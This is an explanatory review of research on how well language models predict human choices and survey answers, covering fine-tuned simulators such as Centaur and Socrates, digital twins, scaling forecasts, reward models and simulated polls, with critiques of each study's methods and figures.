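Even a model that predicts every choice correctly may not explain why people make those choices. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the experiments Binz and colleagues used were not severe tests of the psychological effects that distinguish one theory from another. It adds that it is unclear what psychologists would learn about the mind even if Centaur behaved like a person in severe tests.

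*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. A theory of the mind proposes mechanisms, and these rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory of memory predicts that people remember long lists better than short ones. But a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it. So Centaur's success at predicting behavior doesn't explain why people remember short lists better.

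Orr and colleagues also note that many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur received a written account. Nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they would make the same choices. Centaur's training adjusted only about ten parameters for every choice in Psych-101. Orr and colleagues object that Llama has about 7,000 parameters per choice, but that figure exaggerates how freely the training could fit the data.

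Binz and colleagues write that the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how its predictions could help. In an experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings by four experts, some more reliable than others. An AI model generated a rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A new formula that gave weight to both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

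This answers part of the objection, because a model that explains nothing can still show where an explanation fails. The team seems to have developed and evaluated the new formula on the same choices, so the example would be stronger if they had tested it on new data. Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate response to their critics. Live Science asked them about a later critique for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer when the article appeared.

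For predicting individuals, whether Centaur explains the mind matters less than whether its training carries over to new studies.

### Whole new studies

Oh and Gobet tested their 14 tuned models on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. All 14 had beaten the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. The comparison partly reflects size, because the best untuned model has 14 billion parameters, at least as many as any tuned model. Still, the best tuned model had a loss of 0.79 on the new experiments, compared with 0.87 for the best untuned model. Training on one set of experiments can therefore help on others, though much less reliably.

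Socrates is a model for social science experiments, which usually collect only a few answers from each person. Its developers built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 170 of the experiments and held out the other 40.

The developers report that Socrates's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than its base model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's. When they trained on some of a study's conditions and tested on the others, the improvement was 71%. Learning how people answer a question after reading one argument evidently helps a model predict their answers after another much more accurately.

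These gains concern the distribution of answers. Ahn and colleagues instead measured how well two versions of Socrates predicted people's deviations from the item mean. One version was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the answer each person gave. The other was trained with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one response over another. The table shows de-meaned R².

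| Model | Studies used in training | Held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no fine-tuning on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The version of Socrates that explained the most about people in familiar studies did worst on new ones. The version trained with preference optimization did better on new studies, but scored practically the same as GPT-4o-mini. The developers built Socrates from Qwen2.5-14B, not GPT-4o-mini, so the table can't show exactly what the training added. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B might have scored lower than both versions.

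The 7.57% may also overstate how well Socrates could predict new people's answers in the familiar studies, because its training data came from those studies and may have included answers from some of the same people. For the supervised version, the correlation between predicted and actual item means also fell, from 0.91 on the studies used in training to 0.50 on the held-out ones.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other because they concern different targets. Ahn and colleagues also ran Socrates at a temperature of zero, which suits testing individual predictions but not testing whether responses vary realistically.

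Centaur's training did not transfer to digital twins either. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, Centaur received a psychological summary of each person and had a de-meaned R² of 0.20%. A Llama model of the same size scored 0.18%, while GPT-4.1 scored between 2.5% and 3.7% with the same kind of summary. Llama did no better than Centaur, so Centaur's training did not cause the weak result, but it didn't help, probably because the studies included no long series of earlier choices in the same task.

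### Known people, new questions

Training a model on a person's own answers might teach it enough about that person to predict their answers to new questions. Peng and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' answers in Twin-2K-500, then using it to predict how the same pool of people answered in the new studies.

Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 personas and released its predictions for 1,557 participants in Twin-2K-500. They don't say which 500 people they used, but presumably it was the rest of the sample. If so, the model was tested on new people, but the questions may have been in its training data.

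Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions:

| Measure | GPT-4.1, new studies: before → after | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, as a share of the human spread | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, in points | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |
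| General tendency recovered, in percentage points of variance | 1.55 → 2.22 | 1.99 → 0.89 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in percentage points of variance | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |

After fine-tuning, the spread of both models' answers was closer to the human spread, but the models recovered much less of the person-by-item signal. GPT-4.1 recovered less than half as much as before, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth as much. The added variety was therefore mostly unrelated to the real differences between people.

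Fine-tuning may have damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, a problem Peng and colleagues noticed with GPT-4.1. With a higher temperature and a fixed output format, its average error in the item means fell from 20.3 points to 9.5. But de-meaned R² was still 1.85%, compared with 3.05% for an untuned version at its default temperature. Poor formatting can explain much of the error in the averages, but probably not all of the lost information about individuals.

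These two attempts show that training on a person's answers to some questions doesn't necessarily improve predictions of their answers to others. Two attempts aren't enough to establish that fine-tuning always makes twins worse, and both used little training data compared with Psych-101 or SocSci210.

### Learning questions and learning people

Park and colleagues improved their predictions by fine-tuning a model on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. The fine-tuned model predicted 75.2% of answers exactly, compared with 72.8% for their best simulation without fine-tuning. It closed about 79% of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the accuracy of people's own retest, up from about 67%.

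Giving everyone the most common answer scores only 59.3%, so the other 15.9 points of the 75.2% score must come from information about individuals. Other participants' answers help a model interpret that information. For instance, a model can learn from them how strongly people's comments about religion in an interview correlate with their views on sex before marriage.

A model trained on people's answers to a question learns the average answer, and it can also learn which facts about a person matter for that question. Much of this knowledge is specific to the question. For example, the facts that predict opinions on marriage may be useless for predicting reactions to an advertisement. This would explain why Socrates did well on familiar studies and poorly on new ones.

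Even training on the right questions can't supply information that the persona lacks. This is probably why Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models predicted nearly the same choice for everyone in the economic games.

It is also not enough for the relevant answers to exist. In Twin-2K-500, the ridge regression reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4%, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.9%. If the fine-tuned model's training included the target questions, it failed to learn patterns that the linear regression captured. The amount of training, the choice of examples or the training method could be responsible, but Toubia and colleagues don't report enough detail to tell.

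When a survey asks the same questions every year, training on past answers is a promising way to predict how new respondents will answer. A new question has no past answers to train on, so predicting a person's answer to it requires the more general skill of inferring what they are likely to think or do about some subjects from their answers on others.

Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 is suited to teaching a model how a person's behavior in one experiment predicts their behavior in another because, as Oh and Gobet point out, each person appears in only one experiment. They also found that adding more participants to the same experiments brought smaller and smaller gains. Binz and colleagues want to add information such as age, personality and socioeconomic status to future versions of Psych-101. That would help a model relate behavior to personal characteristics, but learning how one kind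 of behavior predicts another would also require data from many people who each took part in many different experiments.

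## Does accuracy rise with model size, and where does it level off?

Larger models better predict how groups of people answer and, in many psychology experiments, what participants choose. But the gains shrink as models grow, and in about a third of the experiments studied, increasing model size further may not raise accuracy. When models predict which chatbot answer people will vote for, a tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by only one to three percentage points. There is little evidence that size helps a model predict how one person differs from the average.

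### From compute to accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many trained models, that predicts how the loss falls as models get bigger, read more text or use more compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). It is usually a power law:

loss = a × compute^β

The exponent β is negative, so the loss keeps shrinking as compute grows but never reaches zero. If β is −0.25, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.25, or 0.56, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.32. The law is a straight line with slope β on a graph where both axes are logarithmic.

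The line is much flatter for ordinary text prediction than in this example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that under the original scaling laws, published in 2020, doubling the size of a model or its dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent.

To forecast how often a model will be right, researchers need to convert its predicted loss into accuracy. They do this by fitting a curve that relates the two across existing models. To estimate the compute needed for 90% accuracy, they use the curve to find the corresponding loss, then estimate the compute that would produce that loss.

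The second step is less reliable than the first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that even when overall loss falls smoothly, accuracy rises on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on a few.

### Three forecasts about people

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) applied both steps to predictions about people. For the first step, the team used 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. All had the same design and learned from the same web text, with training budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The team identified the model with the best balance of size and training text at each budget, then fitted the scaling law to those models.

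| Data | What the model predicts | Variation in loss explained by compute (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | A participant's next choice in a psychology experiment | 0.97 |
| Americans' Changing Lives | One person's survey answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986 | 0.88 |
| World Values Survey | How the answers of a demographic group are distributed | 0.85 |

The third task tests predictions about groups rather than individuals. Each group has at least 30 people who share seven characteristics, such as country, age, education and religiosity.

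For the second step, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots.

In one slot-machine experiment, the best of 35 models predicted 72% of participants' choices. The researchers estimate that about 40 times as much compute would raise this to 90%. That assumes participants choose consistently enough for 90% to be possible.

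The forecast for scaling is much worse on Americans' Changing Lives, a long-running survey about people's health, relationships and circumstances. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, correctly predicted 65% of the 2019 answers. The team estimates that gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%.

The 77% limit is doubtful. It seems to come from extending a straight line to a loss of zero. On that line, accuracy rises five points when the loss falls by 0.36, and the best model's loss is 0.9:

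65 + 5 × (0.9 ÷ 0.36) = 77.5

But a model with a loss of zero would give a probability of 100% to every answer people gave, so its accuracy would be 100%. The line must bend before it reaches zero loss. In practice, the loss will never reach zero, because nobody could foresee every change in a person's life between surveys. The limit on accuracy depends on how predictable those changes are, which the study didn't measure.

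The compute estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data. Yi 1.5 34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or about 7,000 times the largest compute budget used to fit the scaling law. A model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as Yi would use about seven million times that budget. Ziems and colleagues cite a case where a scaling law was accurate at 300 times the fitted range, and they advise treating their own forecasts as rough magnitudes.

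It is also unclear how well the 65% measures the models' ability to predict people. The prompt usually includes the person's answers to the same question in earlier years, so repeating the most recent answer is a natural baseline. Someone who attended religious services less than once a month in 2011 probably still did in 2019. The study doesn't report how accurate this baseline is.

### Will the error for Myanmar reach zero?

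For the World Values Survey, error is the KL divergence between the predicted and real distributions of answers, which is 0 when they match exactly. The lowest error among the 35 models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. A model would get an error of roughly 0.48 if it predicted an even split on a yes/no question where 95% of people give the same answer.

The scaling law for Myanmar had a slope of −0.25, and Ziems and colleagues conclude that the error would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They get this figure by dividing 0.48 by 0.25, which gives 1.92, and raising 10 to that power. The calculation subtracts 0.25 from the error for every tenfold increase in compute.

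But in the team's own formula, the slope applies to the logarithm of the error, so a tenfold increase multiplies the error by 0.56. With 83 times the compute, the error would fall to about a third of its current value:

0.48 × 83^−0.25 = 0.16

Cutting it by 90% would take 10,000 times the compute. Even if the slope applied to the error itself, the forecast would be wrong, because the line would drop below zero just after 83 times the compute, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

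Chance differences between samples also keep the error above zero. If only 30 people in a group answered a four-option question, even a model that predicted the whole group's views exactly would have an average error of about 0.05.

The team doesn't show the arithmetic behind the other two forecasts. If they made the same mistake there, the slot-machine task would need about 55 times the compute instead of 40, and the five extra points on Americans' Changing Lives could take as little as 70 times instead of over 1,000.

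### Countries that models read less about

General ability indicates how well a model predicts Canadians' answers much more reliably than it does for people in some other countries. Ziems and colleagues combined the 35 models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into one measure. This measure explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

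The team suspected that the models had read too little about some countries, so they searched a one-billion-token sample of web text for mentions of ten large cities in each of eight countries. Canadian cities came up 27,107 times and Myanmar's 761 times. The models' error tracked their general ability more closely for countries whose cities appeared more often (a correlation of 0.7).

These figures measure how consistently error falls as general ability rises, not how fast it falls. Among the 85 models trained on the same text, more compute lowered the error for Myanmar very consistently, with an r² of 0.9. One possible explanation for both results is that the 35 open models were trained on different collections of text, and the amount of text about Myanmar in each collection may matter more than the model's general ability. If so, benchmark scores would be a poor guide to choosing a model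 to simulate a survey there.

For Canada, error was most closely related to scores on commonsense tests and least closely to scores on programming and multi-step reasoning. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a broader comparison of 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. It used 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models' scores on *SimBench* correlated at 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

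SimBench also measures how well models predict the answers of groups. A model scores 0 if its predictions are as accurate as an even split between the options, and 100 if they match the human distribution exactly. If 70% of people choose the first of two options and a model predicts 60%, its prediction is halfway between an even split and the truth, so it scores about 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

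Hu and colleagues describe the relationship with size as log-linear, which means that each doubling of a model's size adds about the same number of points. That already makes every further point more expensive than the last. In their summary of SimBench, Ziems and colleagues add that the largest models gain less than this trend implies, and the scores of one model family illustrate it:

| Model | SimBench score |
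|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 27.6 |

Each doubling of model size added about 10 points between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but only about 3 points between 32 and 72 billion. Three models aren't enough to locate a plateau, but increasing size alone evidently wasn't bringing this family's scores close to 100. Giving models more compute to reason before answering didn't raise their scores.

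### Experiments where scale may not help

Ziems and colleagues expect that scale alone won't improve accuracy in at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments they analyzed. In one, more compute didn't even lower the loss. Participants in that experiment chose between slot machines whose payouts were related, so they could use what they learned from one machine to guess another's value.

In seven other experiments, models with a lower loss were hardly more accurate. But in four of the seven, loss still fell steadily with compute, with an r² of at least 0.80. So larger models were learning something about people's choices in those four, even though their accuracy hardly improved.

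A larger model can have a lower loss than a smaller one without being more accurate. Suppose a player picks machine A 60% of the time, and a small model gives A a probability of 52% while a larger one gives it 60%. The larger model's probability is exactly right, so its loss is lower (0.673 compared with 0.686). But both models predict A every time, so both are right 60% of the time, and no model could do better without a way to tell in which rounds the player will pick another machine. Flat accuracy can therefore mean that models have reached the limit set by people's own inconsistency, or that they are missing a pattern in people's behavior. Only asking people to repeat their choices could distinguish between the two.

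The experiments with weak results include studies of choices between gambles. Inconsistency is a plausible explanation there, since Ziems and colleagues note that the same person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. Other experiments with weak results involve remembering an old task while learning a new one, or learning from related tasks that sometimes call for very different strategies.

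The models may also have been too small to pick up these tasks from a prompt. To test this, the team fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about a ninth of the Psych-101 training data. They tested the models on the five experiments where scale had seemed to help least and on two where it had seemed to help most.

Larger models did significantly better in both favorable experiments but in only one of the five difficult ones. The exception was a study of whether students' patience explains how much they explore. Its participants may differ from the people whose writing dominates the web, and fine-tuning could have corrected for that. In the other four, an 8-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over a much smaller one.

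The training method probably doesn't explain the flat results, since the two favorable experiments used the same method and found an effect of size. But the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence about models many times larger.

More capable models can become worse at predicting people. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tested how well the probability a language model assigns to each word predicts how long people reading Chinese spend on it. On one set of reading data, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted best. On two others, past a certain size, larger models predicted reading times less well than smaller ones. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that getting better at predicting text doesn't necessarily make a model more like a human reader.

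### Votes between answers

The main evidence on scale for reward models comes from WorldPM. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on user votes for 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then tracked their loss on 12 tests of three kinds.

The first kind of test contains deceptive answers, such as well-written ones that are off topic or contain an inserted error. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size.

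Consistent improvement on tests with verifiable answers, in subjects such as math, code and science, required a large model. As training went on, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of these tests, the 7-billion model improved slightly on some and got worse on others, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them.

The third kind of test measures subjective preferences, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained raters and GPT-4. More training data didn't help on these tests, where the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. The 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

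Noisy votes could explain why the loss stops falling, but noise alone doesn't explain why it would rise. Noise also fits poorly with the results for the trained raters, because their judgments went through quality control and predictions of them still didn't improve. Arena votes also contain more signal than most reward models capture, since the Arena's own reward model predicted them clearly better than a public one did.

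A second explanation is that forum users and test raters prefer different styles. Early in training, WorldPM relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of forum pairs where users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data and larger models, it relied less on length and formatting. This made it better at predicting forum votes, but would lower its score on a test whose raters like long, heavily formatted answers.

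Wang and colleagues tested this by adding four style features (length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages) to each model's score and fitting the weights that best predicted the labels. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on the Arena votes and the trained raters' judgments, but not on GPT-4's. Style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of size. But more forum data still didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation.

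This leaves a mismatch between the two groups of voters. People who upvote answers on Stack Exchange may reward things that chatbot users don't care about, and learning the forum's taste more precisely won't help with someone else's. If so, size should help more once a model trains on data closer to the test. The team fine-tuned WorldPM on three sets of comparisons between chatbot answers and measured its accuracy on Arena votes, again correcting for style:

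| Data used for fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.8% | 68.9% |

The larger model was better each time, by 1.8 to 3.1 points with the forum training and by 1.4 to 2.0 points without it. So scale helps with subjective preferences, but slowly. The lack of improvement in the first tests was probably due mostly to the mismatch and to style. Noise must eventually limit accuracy, but these results don't show that the models have reached that limit.

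Tests of personalized reward models give conflicting results on whether larger models are more accurate. On the questions that Ma and colleagues matched to users' rubrics, InternLM2's reward model scored 66% to 75% with 7 billion parameters and 63% to 67% with 20 billion, depending on the subject. On Li and colleagues' writing-style test in *PersRM-R1*, Llama 3.1 scored 77% on news articles with 8 billion parameters and 94% with 70 billion.

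The tasks probably explain the difference. In the style test, the model had a sample of the author's writing, and a more capable model can compare texts more carefully. In the rubric test, the models had no information about the user, so extra ability could not help. Neither test used choices that people had made for themselves, so these results are weak evidence about whether larger models predict such choices better.

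### Do newer releases do better?

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the practical question is often whether to switch to the latest release. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared successive releases in 10 product lines in October 2026. Each model received eleven facts, such as age, education and position, about each of 100 real employees from a Lithuanian survey, and answered the survey's 68 questions about work in their place.

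The researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the full human sample. The score combines the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and three other properties. In 8 of the 10 model lines, the newest release scored lower than the one before it in the comparison. Five of these drops were larger than chance would explain, but the one gain was not. The table shows these six lines.

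| Earlier release → newest release | Scores | Change | Change without the noisiest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → 5.5 | 0.74 → 0.61 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.61 → 0.51 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini → GPT-6 Luna | 0.74 → 0.62 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.3 → 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code → K3 | 0.80 → 0.64 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| GLM 5.2 → 5.3 | 0.64 → 0.70 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

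The noisiest component measures whether attitudes to change affect performance through engagement, as they do in the human data. Even two samples of 100 real people differ a lot on it. Without this component, the newest release still scores lower in 9 of the 10 lines, but most of the drops are small.

The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its size. The study also covers only one survey in one country, and it limited or switched off the models' reasoning. Three of the model lines changed size class between releases. The results suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily a better simulator, but they don't show that newer models are generally worse.

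Newer models also gave less varied answers, with a spread typically 46% of the human spread, compared with 56% for older models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training chatbots to give moderate answers may have caused this, though they didn't test it. If they are right, a developer could make a model larger and more capable but its simulated population less realistic.

### Averages improve more than individuals

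The same survey shows that a larger or better model may not help with individuals, because the eleven facts in each profile contain little information about how that person will answer. For a typical question, the correlation across people between a model's answers and the real ones was only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model. A simple regression on the same facts reached 0.15. That regression predicted each person's answers only 1% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

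Park and colleagues' interviews are a better test because they contain far more information about each person. But Claude Opus 5.5 beat the much older GPT-4o by about 4 points whether the models had the interviews or only demographic facts. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from knowing more about how people usually answer.

Other studies also suggest that newer models are not always better at predicting individuals. When Ahn and colleagues looked only at people's deviations from the item mean, GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) predicted people's personality traits from their writing and found that many models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for anyone. The clearest exception was GPT-4, an older model.

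The newest models with published results on predicting individuals seem to be Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. As of early December 2026, there appear to be none for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so nobody can yet say whether the most capable models are any better at it.

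## Whose answers, and which kinds of question, do models get wrong?

Simulated people tend to be too similar to each other, too typical of their demographic groups and too well informed. Models also predict some groups' answers less accurately than others', though part of that difference may come from how researchers measure accuracy. In the most favorable study, richer information about each person roughly halved most of these errors but eliminated none.

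### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five consistent patterns in how digital twins differed from people across their 19 studies: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. They preregistered the studies but not the search for these patterns, so the list is exploratory.

Insufficient individuation means twins' answers stay too close to the answer the model would give for anyone. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, 400 people rated the fairness of charges such as hotel resort fees on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were nearly the same for people (3.28) and their twins (3.27), but the standard deviation was 1.24 for people and 0.62 for twins.

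The researchers also found that twins were closer to the same model with an empty persona (an average gap of 17.5 points on a 0–100 scale) than to the people they represented (25.2 points). They count this as a failure, but the test is hard to pass. When a model has little information about a person, its most accurate prediction is close to the average, and therefore close to a generic answer. The formula for squared error implies that even a perfectly scaled predictor would pass only if its correlation with people's answers exceeded about 0.71, and people's own inconsistency may limit that correlation to about 0.78. The result shows that the twins captured little about individuals, which could happen even if they used their information well.

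Stereotyping means relying too much on demographic facts. Twins with a full survey record were only 13.2 points away from twins with demographics alone, but the same objection applies to this comparison. A question about government regulation of fees gives more direct evidence. With each step on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, support for regulation fell by 0.44 points out of seven among people and by 0.97 among twins. The difference between the two ends of the scale is therefore 1.8 points among people and 3.9 among twins.

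Ideological biases are consistent leanings in the twins' stated opinions. Peng and colleagues describe the twins as "pro-human" and "pro-technology". For example, the twins were more likely than people to answer that others can be trusted, and their answers were less negative about hiring algorithms. In one study, 999 people and their twins rated job postings, some from companies that screened applicants by algorithm. Algorithmic screening lowered people's ratings of how much a company encouraged social interaction by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered the twins' ratings by only 0.09.

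It is less clear whether twins also lean toward one political party. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers. Park and colleagues found almost no lean on 92 survey questions related to ideology. Simulations based on demographics leaned 0.03 standard deviations toward liberal answers, and those based on interviews and surveys leaned 0.01 toward conservative ones. Differences in the personas, questions or models could explain the disagreement.

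Hyper-rationality means that twins are more knowledgeable and more rational than people, as the simulations in economic games also were. In the fee study, people picked the correct definition of each fee from four options 51.75% of the time and twins 99.88%, even though the prompt included instructions to account for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty and biases.

### Famous experiments and new ones

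Twins sometimes reproduced published findings better than they reproduced the answers of the people in the study. One example is the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option applies unless they act. In an organ-donation scenario from a well-known 2003 paper, the twins showed a strong default effect, but the participants showed none. In a new scenario about green energy, only the participants showed the effect.

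The same thing happened in a study of misinformation. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them favor true news over false when deciding what to share. With entertaining headlines, the prompts had no detectable effect on the 1,003 participants. Among their twins, two versions of the prompt widened the sharing gap between true and false headlines by 0.61 and 0.44 points on a six-point scale. A company that checks its twins only against famous experiments could overestimate how well they predict behavior in new ones.

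On average, the twins' answers correlated less with people's answers when one answer was more socially desirable, and the twins seemed to favor that answer. The correlation was also lower when people had to make a positive or negative evaluation, and higher for cognitive tasks and questions about people's interactions with technology.

But twins can do well on a topic overall without accurately predicting individuals' answers. In a study of online privacy, each person judged how much one of six advertising practices violated their privacy. The twins ranked the six practices almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But for three practices, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was between −0.07 and 0.09. For the other three, every twin answered "not at all", so no correlation could be calculated.

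### Which people models predict better

Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues looked for it by training a machine-learning model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

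Differences by gender, race and age were small in the hiring study, the only one in which researchers examined them separately. The twins' average rating of how much they valued training opportunities differed detectably from the human average for participants under 50, but not for older participants.

The advantage for moderates may be partly an artifact, because their answers are more often close to the average. If Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 70, 80 and 90, a model that predicts 80 for all three is exactly right about Ben and wrong about the other two, although it uses no information about any of them. Comparing twins within each group with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question would show how much of the advantage this explains.

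Park and colleagues measured such differences on the General Social Survey. The table shows the gap in exact-match accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points. The last column shows the same gap for how well people matched their own answers when retested after two weeks.

| Groups compared | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interviews and surveys | People's own retest |
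|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some groups repeat their own answers more consistently than others, so even a model with equally good information about every group could show accuracy gaps of a few points. When the model was given only demographics, the education gap in accuracy was about twice as large as the education gap in people's consistency. When it was given interviews and survey answers, none of the three gaps was larger than the corresponding gap in the retest.

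Richer information didn't narrow every gap. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Gaps by race were between 1.8 and 3.6 points in all the simulations, and gaps by gender were at most 0.8 points.

### Simulated opinion polls

Errors about groups matter most in polling, where people often want to know how Democrats differ from Republicans or younger voters from older ones. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). According to a companion chapter, the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate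 public opinion*).

Verasight, a company that sells surveys, found the opposite error with a system called THESEUS. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the system predicted that every party's supporters would be more evenly split than they were. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole sample.

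The overall error can be smaller than the error for any party because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 10% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans approve of a president, and a model predicts 24% and 76%. Its prediction is 14 points too high for Democrats and 12 points too low for Republicans. If the parties are the same size, it predicts 50% approval overall when the true figure is 49%. Errors can also cancel when a model exaggerates the difference between parties, so an accurate national figure is little evidence that the figures for each group are right.

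Answers to familiar questions were also much easier to predict. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors that the model repeats for every simulated person.

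Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites a similar result from 2025. Simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real figures on frequently asked political questions, but the error averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Chance explains part of the largest errors, because in a real subgroup of 30 people, a percentage near 50% typically varies by about 9 points from sample to sample.

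### An audit of 37 models

A full set of simulated answers may not resemble a real person's, even when each answer looks plausible. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models on a Lithuanian employee survey in *Plausible but Not Valid* and found that newer releases did no better than older ones. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the simulated questionnaires from real ones.

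For the median model, the classifier's AUC was 0.99. Given one simulated and one real respondent picked at random, the classifier scores the simulated one as more likely to be artificial 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each simulated respondent used too little of the answer scale. A real employee may agree strongly with one statement and reject the next, while a simulated one gives milder answers to both. A real person's answers to the 68 questions typically had a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person's. This narrow range within each person's answers is separate from the lack of variation between people.

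Such differences can mislead researchers who analyze simulated data. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a prediction formula to simulated respondents and tested it on real ones, its average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the average for everyone. A formula fitted to real respondents reached 0.28. The simulated data also showed statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

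A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with realistic answer frequencies and correlations, matched the best language model in these simulations. After learning from other employees' answers, the copula scored 0.82 for overall similarity to the human sample, compared with 0.81 for the model. The real answers of the 100 people whom the models were simulating scored 0.89.

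However, the audit found little sign of stereotyping. Changing only the job role in a profile moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, and changing gender moved them by 0.06. Models may exaggerate group differences less on attitudes to work than on political questions, where the stereotypes are stronger.

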